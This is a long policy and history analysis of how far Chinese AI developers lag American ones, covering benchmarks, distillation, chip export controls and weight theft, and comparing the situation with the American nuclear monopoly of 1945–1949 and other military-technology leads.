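The function σ turns the difference between a model's ability and a problem's difficulty into the probability that the model solves it, which is 50 per cent when the two are equal. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results. On its scale, an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. It should solve about 93 per cent of the problems that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

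In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which implied a lag of only two months. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Some of CAISI's results show how honest testing could produce both findings.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
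| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The first two tests are now so easy that they barely distinguish between leading models. Developers can also tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, whereas PortBench is private. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and so overstate the gap.

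CAISI guarded against that error by running V4 Pro on chips it rented and reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. Part of CAISI's job is to advance American leadership in AI, so it could have an interest in finding a large gap, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

UK AISI's range also covers two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the simulated attack than another seven-month-old model that was not a leader in hacking even when new. The institute gives the simulations less weight because it has few of them, but they are closer to a real operation, in which one failed step can stop everything after it.

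Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, led to the sharpest disagreement. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its results in building web interfaces. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted the results on Moonshot's own published benchmarks and found that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

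The British and American institutes then tested Kimi K3 on 41 security flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, which the best American models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, and that their overall estimate for Kimi K3 was less certain because it relied on this one benchmark.

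A model can therefore match the leaders at web design and be far behind at hacking, which matters more to anyone who wants AI for military power. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. The British institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so its later result suggests that followers were catching up. But Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. Even if the lead is eight months, one of the larger estimates, a six-month pause for safety work, which Aschenbrenner thinks a leader might need, would use up most of it.

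### Research, staff and open-weight models

Followers can catch up in several ways, and the oldest is to read what the leader publishes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although DeepMind had released limited information. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, some using several times less computing power for training.

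Researchers who change jobs carry unpublished knowledge with them, but this probably helps American companies as much as Chinese ones. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Companies in both countries can also learn from each other's published work, since American companies can read DeepSeek's papers and study its models.

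Copying an idea still takes time. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests they have a lot to work out for themselves.

A follower can also make its own discoveries. DeepSeek invented methods that save computing power, and a shortage of chips gives a company a good reason to look for more such methods. But experiments need chips too, so Epoch AI doubts that companies with less computing power will make discoveries faster than the leaders. *Kimi K3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, attributes Moonshot's success to doing many known things well on a larger scale, without a single breakthrough.

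China currently gives away more through open-weight releases than the United States does. Epoch AI notes that nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. American companies, like everyone else, can therefore download almost any Chinese model, but Chinese companies cannot download the American leader's. Even a country with no AI industry can have a model roughly half a year behind the best if it has the chips to run it, and nobody can take the model back. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

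The United States could therefore keep a constant lead over China while its lead over every other country shrank. This would change if Chinese developers stopped releasing their best models. Alibaba seemed to be moving toward this in early 2026, but according to a discussion on Interconnects, it later announced that its next big model would be open-weight, and Xi Jinping publicly committed China to openness as a strategy.

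### Distillation and theft

A follower can copy abilities from a closed model by distillation, in which it collects the model's outputs and trains its own model on them. This costs much less than discovering how to produce such outputs. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models.

Distillation requires little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. But smaller copies perform worse. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent.

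Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It works best for narrow skills. To build a reasoning model, developers usually have to add training by trial and error, which requires their own practice problems and a lot of computing power.

How much distillation helped the best Chinese models is disputed. According to Interconnects, it contributed to Kimi K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* takes a middle position, arguing that Chinese companies have excellent researchers and strong models of their own, and that distillation helps them with the expensive last stretch. The venture capital firm expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but not to end it.

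The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so poor at hacking. A model trained on another's answers would learn little about tasks that the other refuses to do, and American companies' public models have safeguards against dangerous hacking requests. But Kimi K3 could have scored just as poorly if Moonshot had spent less effort on hacking, so test scores alone cannot show where a model's abilities came from.

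An American company could protect its lead by selling its best model only to selected customers, or by not selling it at all, but it would lose revenue that pays for its next model. A government project would not face this trade-off, which is one of the better arguments for a closed national programme. However, such a programme would give up the private money that now pays for most of the work.

Stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters, would help a follower more than distillation could. The thief would have the whole model, with no lag for that model, and could remove its safeguards. The lead would start to grow again with the next model unless the thief could steal that one too or learn enough from the first to keep up. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that China has penetrated every leading American company, but this is a claim about access and does not show that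 anyone has taken weights. A theft might not appear in the published lags, because a government that had stolen a model would have good reason not to release it.

### Chips and export controls

Followers mainly lack computing power. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, by Epoch AI's count. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. That is more than the capital cost of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates at $6.4 billion. The data centre has the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

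Some of this difference comes from money, since Anthropic has far more revenue than a Chinese start-up, and some comes from American limits on chip exports. China's own chips cannot yet make up the shortfall. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip as fast as the chip can process it. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei's total computing power from that year's chips would therefore be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11 per cent.

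Software is another handicap for Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their programming tools as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. However, Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train some. An executive at Huawei, which sells Chinese chips, claimed in 2025 that the country's chipmakers had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

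The controls also don't fully cut off China's access to foreign chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese companies can also rent foreign chips through cloud services.

It is much harder to show that the controls have lengthened China's lag. The United States imposed the first broad controls in October 2022, and Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries begins in 2023, so it doesn't cover the period before them. The lag was longest in 2024, at 14 months, and has been shorter since. Epoch AI guesses that the lag has held fairly steady because the gap in computing power has too. The controls may have stopped China from catching up completely, but nobody can observe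 what would have happened without them.

Chinese developers have also needed less computing power than the leaders to reach a given level. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, and came within two index points of it less than six months later. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, but even if it is off by a factor of two or three, Kimi K2.5 used much less. A follower can do this when others have already run the experiments that failed, but to overtake the leader it would have to run its own.

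The case for the controls therefore depends more on the next few years than on the record so far. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping them, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Beijing's own restrictions on H200 imports make sales on that scale less likely. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap with the United States may be widening. If leading companies can use their chips to run AI that speeds up their research, a shortage of chips will set followers back more than it does today.

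### Designs, uranium and proof in AI

The Soviet lag came mostly from a delay in starting, which ended when Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work. Chinese companies are already building advanced models, so they now start late only when a new method appears. OpenAI ended one such delay when it released o1, which proved that reasoning models worked. To prolong such a delay, a company would have to hide its success as well as its method, which is difficult if it sells the result.

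Algorithms are most like the bomb drawings that Klaus Fuchs supplied, since they spare a follower some mistakes but not the expensive work of production. Stolen weights would be more valuable, because the follower would not have to repeat the computation used to train them. It would be as if Fuchs had sent Moscow a finished bomb that it could copy. Distillation has no counterpart in the Soviet case, because the Soviet Union could not pay for access to American bombs and learn to build its own by using them.

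Chips correspond to uranium, and here the United States has a stronger position than Leslie Groves had. A country can find uranium by prospecting, but if it cannot buy advanced chips it has to learn to make them. China's state programme does not expect to do that with its own most advanced machines before 2028. However, a shortage of uranium could stop the Soviet programme from running a reactor at all, whereas a shortage of chips leaves China with smaller models and fewer copies of them. So far that has kept China months rather than years behind the United States.

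## What the American nuclear monopoly gained, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 to August 1949, a period historians call the nuclear monopoly. This period is a good test of the claim that the first country to develop a powerful technology gains decisive power, because the Soviet Union had no bomb. The United States used two bombs against Japan and then tried, with much less success, to turn its monopoly into influence over Moscow.

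### The bombs and Japan's surrender

An American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. Late on 8 August the Soviet Union declared war on Japan, and within hours its armies invaded Japanese-held Manchuria. The second bomb fell on Nagasaki on the morning of 9 August. Early on 10 August Emperor Hirohito broke a deadlock among his ministers and offered to surrender if he could keep his throne. On 14 August he accepted the Allies' terms.

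Historians disagree about which shock mattered more. Sadao Asada and Richard Frank give more weight to the bomb. Asada points out that Hirohito told his foreign minister on 8 August, before the Soviet declaration, that the war had to end. Japan's army planned to make an invasion so bloody that the Americans would offer better terms, but with the bomb, the Americans might not need to invade. The bomb also gave the generals an excuse, since they could say science had beaten them.

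Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues in *Racing the Enemy* (2005) that the Soviet attack did more than the atomic bombs to bring about Japan's surrender. Japan's leaders had hoped that Stalin, who was still neutral, would help them negotiate a better peace, and the invasion ended that hope. Their war council did not meet until the morning of 9 August, three days after Hiroshima but only hours after the Soviet attack. American firebombing had already burned more than 60 Japanese cities without bringing surrender.

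Hirohito's statements support both explanations for Japan's surrender. His public broadcast on 15 August mentioned the bomb but not the Soviet Union, while his message to the armed forces two days later did the reverse. Each shock probably removed a different reason for fighting on, and nobody can show that either alone would have been enough to end the war.

Even if the bomb was decisive, Japan was an unusually easy target. It was already losing badly, its navy could not break the American blockade, and American bombers could reach its cities almost at will. Truman had implied that bombs were coming off a production line, but American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Strategic bombing* notes that the United States did not yet have a real stockpile. On 10 August, Groves expected a third bomb to be ready in about a week.

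### The stockpile

The number of American bombs grew slowly for the first three years. The table compares figures based on official releases with higher estimates that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists still printed in 2006.

| Year | Official figures | Higher estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

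The government kept these numbers secret until 1993, according to Norris's *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Before then, outside estimates could be very wrong. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile*, by Norris, Cochran and Arkin, put the total for 1950 at 700, more than twice the official figure. It also put the total at the end of June 1947 at 13 bombs, which matches the official number for that year, so some of the difference between the two columns may be bombs that the laboratories finished later in the same year.

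The bombs in the stockpile were also not ready to drop. In April 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission reported to Truman on what it had inherited from the Army, probably enough parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. The main model, the Mark III, was an improved version of the Nagasaki bomb. Norris and colleagues describe it as too large and heavy, with a weak tail and an overly complex firing system. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one.

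The United States also had limited means of delivering its bombs. Each B-29 bomber could carry only one atomic bomb. Rosenberg counted only about 30 suitably modified B-29s through 1948, all in a single unit in New Mexico. The planes needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets and return. Their crews were badly prepared. When General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, in January 1949, not one crew completed the mission as planned.

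The first mass-produced bomb, the Mark 4, went into production in March 1949, more than three and a half years after the first American test and five months before the first Soviet one. The United States therefore could not build the arsenal that people imagined it had in 1945 until its monopoly was nearly over.

Few Americans knew how weak the arsenal was. Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put atomic energy under civilian control, complained about the secrecy in a 1949 speech. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes him asking whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs". Stalin may have had a better idea of the total than most of Congress did, because Klaus Fuchs had told the Soviets how fast the Americans were making fissile material. Secrecy may therefore have done little to make a small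 arsenal look larger to Moscow.

### What an atomic offensive would have done

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, shows that American officers thought of the bomb as a more powerful way to do what their bombers had done to Germany and Japan. They did not expect it to win a war by itself. Pincher, the first plan for war with the Soviet Union, drawn up in 1946, called for atomic attacks on oil, transport and arms factories from bases in Britain, Egypt and India. Meanwhile, the United States would mobilise for an invasion that the bombing might make unnecessary. Later plans allowed for a smaller army but still emphasised industrial targets.

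In May 1949 a committee of two officers from each service gave the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, the first systematic estimate of what such an attack would achieve. They assessed the Trojan plan, which called for 133 bombs. Their report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues), assumed that all the bombs would reach 70 target areas in about 30 days, because the committee had been instructed to leave the chances of delivery to a separate study. The estimate was therefore close to a best case.

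They concluded that the attack could kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. Oil refineries would suffer more than other industries, so the Soviet armed forces would soon be critically short of fuel. But the industrial losses would not be permanent. The bombing would neither make the Soviet government surrender nor seriously weaken its control, and it would confirm Soviet propaganda for most Soviet citizens and increase their will to fight.

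Harmon's committee also expected the Soviet army to still be able to advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. The Joint Chiefs accepted most of the committee's conclusions but regarded its predictions about Soviet morale as informed opinion. There was good reason to take those predictions seriously, because the Soviet Union had just won a war in which it lost about ten times as many people as the committee expected the atomic attack to kill.

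The same officers still wanted the United States to prepare to use as many atomic bombs as possible, because nothing else could do so much damage so fast. They also expected an early attack to make it easier for other forces to win with fewer losses. The bomb was extremely valuable for fighting a war, but it did not allow the United States to dictate terms.

The war plan that the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949 reflected the committee's findings. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the planners expected to lose Western Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, and then fight their way back onto the continent, much as the Allies had from 1942 to 1945. The scattered Soviet evidence suggests that Moscow expected a similar war.

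### Bargaining with Stalin

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and Truman partly shared this hope. Holloway thinks Truman bombed Japan mainly to end the war, and that the effect on Stalin was a secondary reason that confirmed the decision. Stalin saw the bombing as a move against him and decided that the worst response would be to look frightened.

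Stalin called his policy "tenacity and steadfastness". It first showed in September 1945, when the foreign ministers met in London to discuss the peace settlement. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, jokingly asked Byrnes, the US secretary of state, whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and Byrnes joked that he might take it out. Molotov gave little ground, and the conference ended without agreement. In December Byrnes accepted token changes to the Soviet-backed governments of Romania and Bulgaria.

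Moscow did back down in several disputes during the monopoly, but in each one it faced other pressures besides the bomb.

| Dispute | What Moscow did | Other pressure on Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation of Japan, 1945 | Dropped a request to occupy northern Hokkaido | American forces already dominated Japan |
| Eastern Europe, 1945–1948 | Kept control and tightened it | Little, since its army occupied most of the region |
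| Northern Iran, 1946 | Withdrew its troops after missing a deadline | A complaint at the United Nations and a promise of oil |
| Turkish Straits, 1946 | Stopped pressing for a share in their defence | Turkish refusal and American warships |
| Control of atomic energy, 1946 | Rejected the American plan | Little |
| Berlin, 1948–1949 | Lifted its blockade after 11 months | The airlift and a Western counter-blockade |

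Moscow mostly gave way where it had no army in place or could leave without losing much, and it kept the countries its army already held. Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, dates the basic American policy to the Potsdam Conference of July 1945, when Byrnes accepted Soviet domination of Eastern Europe and aimed to keep the Soviets out of the West. That division was made before Hiroshima and changed little during the four years of American monopoly.

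Holloway finds that the bomb made the Soviet Union more cautious about starting a war but also less willing to compromise, in case compromise looked like weakness. This unwillingness weakens the expectation that a lead will produce concessions, because a rival that thinks it is facing blackmail has a reason to refuse even a reasonable offer.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States made a conditional offer to give up its nuclear monopoly. Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material, and would inspect countries for secret nuclear work. Violators would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls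 were working.

The order of these steps was the main obstacle. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing weapons first, and set up controls later. Baruch's plan would have opened the Soviet Union to inspectors while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check that the Soviets were not building a bomb. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

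In December the United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. A fairer proposal might have failed too. Stalin had ordered his crash programme ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and even a generous plan would have left only the Americans with experience of building a bomb.

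The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent for the deal Aschenbrenner would offer China than the Non-Proliferation Treaty he cites, because the United States made the offer when it had a complete monopoly. The Soviet Union preferred to catch up, and hoped to do so even when it had no bomb and very little uranium. That weakens a reply Aschenbrenner could make, that China would accept only when it had no hope of catching up.

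### Berlin and Western Europe

In June 1948 the Soviets cut the road and rail routes to West Berlin, a Western-held area deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. The United States and Britain supplied more than two million people there by air. In July Truman sent B-29s, the type of aircraft that had bombed Hiroshima, to Europe, including bases in Britain. Holloway calls this the most overt use of the bomb in support of foreign policy during the period. However, these B-29s lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic weapons.

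The blockade lasted another ten months, so the bombers did not force a quick retreat. They may have discouraged the Soviets from shooting down transport planes, which could have started a war. But Stalin had reason to avoid war even without the bombers, and the Americans also avoided force by choosing an airlift over an armed convoy. Moscow lifted the blockade in May 1949 because the airlift had worked, even through the winter, and the blockade was pushing West Germany closer to the Western powers.

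The clearest benefit of the monopoly was the confidence it gave the United States and its allies. Holloway credits the bomb with making the United States more willing to commit to defending Western Europe, as it formally did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. In March 1949, Winston Churchill claimed that only the American bomb had kept Europe from becoming communist. His claim is hard to test because the Soviet Union was in ruins, and American studies at the time concluded that it would avoid a major war for several years.

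The bomb also saved money. Freedman and Michaels (2019), in *Strategy for an Atomic Monopoly*, explain that it let the United States put off hard choices about military policy. The country sent most of its wartime army home, although the Soviets kept more troops in Europe. But because the United States relied on a few unassembled bombs to balance the large Soviet army, it had little to bargain with if Moscow ignored them.

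### The debate on preventive war

A temporary nuclear monopoly gives its owner a reason to attack early. The argument is that if the rival is going to build the weapon and a war is likely, it is better to fight before the rival can strike back. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened rival to sabotage an AI project, and a preventive war would be the leader's version of that sabotage.

Some prominent people found the argument convincing. The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the Manhattan Project, wanted the United States to attack before the Soviets could build an arsenal. *Historical Trends on Preemption* includes the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Churchill in its account of the debate. Gentile also found the idea in military circles, often expressed in guarded language because it conflicted with the belief that Americans do not strike first.

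The idea of striking first reached the White House in the official evaluation of the Bikini tests, completed in December 1947. A board under Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that the only effective defence against atomic attack was to strike an enemy before it could do serious damage. The board wanted the country to rethink what counts as aggression. The Joint Chiefs marked these passages for Truman and told him that the choice was political, but they did not argue against the proposal.

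Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war. In his memoirs he wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". When General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, publicly called for preventive war later that year, the Air Force removed him from his post. Both men spoke after the Soviet test, when the best moment for their policy had passed.

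Marc Trachtenberg's essay "A 'Wasting Asset'" examines this problem from 1949 to 1954. A wasting asset loses value over time, and American officials could see that their nuclear advantage was one. The essay also reinterprets NSC-68, the secret strategy paper that officials wrote in April 1950 in response to the Soviet bomb. It argues that they wanted to build such overwhelming strength that they could push Soviet power back, ideally without fighting, whereas most people remember NSC-68 as a plan to contain the Soviet Union.

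The officials who had wanted a large military lead in order to use it were out of office by the time the country had one. Rearmament began in late 1950, but it took two years to change the military balance, and by then Truman was about to leave office. The next secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, opposed an aggressive policy, and by the end of 1954 the government had settled for defence. In 1955 the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200.

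*Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes American restraint during the monopoly mainly to moral aversion. This fits Truman, who did not want to use the bomb again. But military weakness was also a reason for restraint. A preventive attack in 1948 would have started a long war for which the United States had too few bombs, and the Americans would probably have lost Western Europe, which they were trying to protect. Most forecasters also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did, so a president with doubts might have seen no need to decide quickly.

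The argument for attacking also depended on war being likely. Von Neumann thought it was, but the Cold War ended without a nuclear exchange. Luck may have played a part, so this does not prove that he was wrong about the odds. It does show that a choice between war "now or later" left out the possibility that war would not happen at all.

### What the statistics show about nuclear coercion

Political scientists have since used data from many disputes to test whether nuclear weapons help countries get their way. The results of two studies in the same 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* seem to conflict.

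In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour. About 20 per cent of threats from nuclear states succeeded, compared with about 32 per cent of those from other states. After adjusting for other differences, they found no sign that nuclear weapons improved the chance of success.

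They argue that a threat works best when a state could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition. They destroy territory instead of capturing it, and using one to win a modest concession would turn much of the world against the user. The threatened state knows this, so it may not believe the threat.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* examines 26 pairs of opposing states in 20 crises where both sides had nuclear weapons. The state with the larger arsenal achieved its goals in 14 pairs (54 per cent), and the state with the smaller one in 4 (15 per cent). Kroenig attributes this to the risk of nuclear war. Both sides would suffer terribly, but the one with fewer weapons would suffer more and so tends to back down first.

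Both results can be true because the studies measure different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether nuclear states are better than others at forcing changes. Kroenig counts a state as successful if it achieves its goals, which may only be to keep what it already has. Nuclear weapons could help a state resist pressure but be of little use in applying it, and the American record from 1945 to 1949 seems to fit that pattern.

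Both studies have weaknesses. Kroenig's 26 pairs come from only 20 crises, so some crises are counted more than once. Sechser and Fuhrmann count threats, so their data would miss any state that gave in to a nuclear power before being threatened. They tried to correct for this, but statistical adjustment can't fully make up for unrecorded cases.

Neither study provides much evidence about a nuclear monopoly. Kroenig leaves out 1945 to 1949 because only one side had the bomb. Sechser and Fuhrmann include those years, but Holloway notes that Truman never made an explicit nuclear threat against the Soviet Union, so the data cannot show how Stalin would have responded to one.

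### Too short, too small or unused

The monopoly may have gained so little because the lead was too short to exploit, the arsenal was too small to win with, or the government was unwilling to use it. Each explanation has different implications for later leads.

The size of the arsenal is the best explanation until about 1949. The United States could not have disarmed or defeated the Soviet Union with the bombs and aircraft it had, even if Truman had wanted to. If this was the main reason, the date of a first success matters much less than how quickly the leader can turn it into usable strength. Mass-produced bombs were entering the stockpile for only months of the four-year monopoly. Software would not impose the same delay, because developers can copy a finished AI model in hours. But running millions of copies takes chips, and using them in war takes weapons and trained people.

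A longer monopoly would have helped with that problem. Production was rising fast, and after another five years the United States would have had thousands of bombs while no other country had any. If this explanation is right, a country should try to extend its lead, as Aschenbrenner recommends, but a longer lead is valuable only if the country would use it.

The Korean War suggests that the United States probably would not have used nuclear weapons even if it had had a larger arsenal during its monopoly. From 1950 to 1953, it had far more bombs than the Soviet Union and considered using them. Holloway lists the reasons against doing so: few good targets in Korea, the danger of a wider war, and strong opposition from allies. President Eisenhower later claimed that nuclear threats had brought the armistice, but Russian archives suggest that Stalin's death was the key event. The Soviets could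 retaliate against Europe by then, so the war does not show exactly what the United States would have done with a larger arsenal while it still had a monopoly.

If the United States lacked the will to use its monopoly, an advocate of racing has to explain why a future leader would act differently. The United States was reluctant partly because using the monopoly fully meant killing millions of people. An AI that could disable a rival's forces without mass killing, as Aschenbrenner imagines, would remove some of that reluctance. It would also make the leader's threats more credible and give the rival a much stronger reason to fear them.

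## How leads in other technologies turned into military power

The American nuclear monopoly lasted about four years, and most other famous leads in military technology were shorter. The table lists seven leads from the twentieth century. Each row covers a narrowly defined capability, because the dates depend on the definition.

| Capability | First | Rival that matched it | Lead | What the leader gained |
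|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | Almost 3 years | A head start, though its own older battleships became obsolete too |
| Aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck | Britain, September 1918 | United States, March 1922 | 3½ years | Little; American and Japanese carrier forces were stronger by 1941 |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years | A more destructive arsenal, with no clear political result |
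| Intercontinental missile, first long-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months | Prestige, followed by a larger American missile force |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | Prestige, and an alarmed rival |
| Laser-guided bombs in combat | United States, 1968 | Soviet Union, 1980s | More than 10 years | Accurate bombing in Vietnam, Iraq and later wars |
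| Stealth combat aircraft in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | About 34 years | Attacks on heavily defended targets, such as Baghdad in 1991 |

The hydrogen bomb shows how much the definition of a lead matters. The American device of 1952 weighed more than 70 tons, too heavy for any aircraft to carry. The Soviet Union first dropped a two-stage bomb from an aircraft in November 1955, six months before the United States did, although the United States already had hydrogen bombs that its bombers could carry.

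The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but the United States was the first to get much military use out of orbit. It recovered the first photographs from a spy satellite in August 1960, and the Soviets followed in 1962. The American photographs helped to end the false alarm about a missile gap.

Precision-guided bombs and stealth aircraft brought the clearest gains in battle. According to CNAS (2019), America's technical edge gave it a decisive advantage over regional opponents for more than two decades after the Cold War. Those opponents, such as Iraq, could build neither weapon. The United States never used them against the Soviet Union, so these wars are evidence of what a long lead achieves against a much weaker country, rather than against the kind of strong rival that worries those racing to build AI.

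Britain fought Germany, the rival that had matched its battleships, at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German shells hit their targets. Britain's remaining advantage was its larger fleet, which had 28 of the new battleships to Germany's 16. It owed that advantage more to its shipyards and budget than to having built the first such ship.

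### Why famous cases are not a sample

The seven cases are famous because the technology worked. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power. A fair sample would include many such failures, along with weapons that worked but that no rival copied. A government deciding whether to start a crash programme does not yet know whether the technology will work or whether rivals will copy it.

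Lists of military innovations also favour single, visible weapons. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) mentions a review of 60 cases of military innovation, drawn from 73 books and articles, in which electricity does not appear. Yet by 1960 electrical equipment made up 30 per cent of the cost of a British warship.

People at the time were looking for an electrical superweapon. Richard Gatling, inventor of the Gatling gun, imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. In the 1930s, rumours of a German "death ray" worried Britain's Air Ministry, which asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into the idea. He thought such a weapon unlikely and suggested using radio waves to detect aircraft instead, an idea that became radar.

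Even without these biases, seven cases could not show why some leads lasted longer than others. The later weapons were more complex, but the United States was also richer when it built them, and its rival was struggling. Several researchers have tried to separate such causes by comparing how different countries adopted the same technology.

### Money and organisation

Britain built the first true aircraft carrier and then lost its lead, despite having a large navy and plenty of experience. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) explains such reversals with his adoption-capacity theory. Under this theory, a country needs enough money to buy or build a new technology and armed forces that can change how they recruit, train and fight.

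Rich, established powers can adopt an innovation and stay ahead if it is expensive but fits their existing habits. If it requires a major reorganisation, they may be the slowest to change, and a more flexible newcomer can overtake them. Besides carriers, Horowitz studied battleship fleets, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing.

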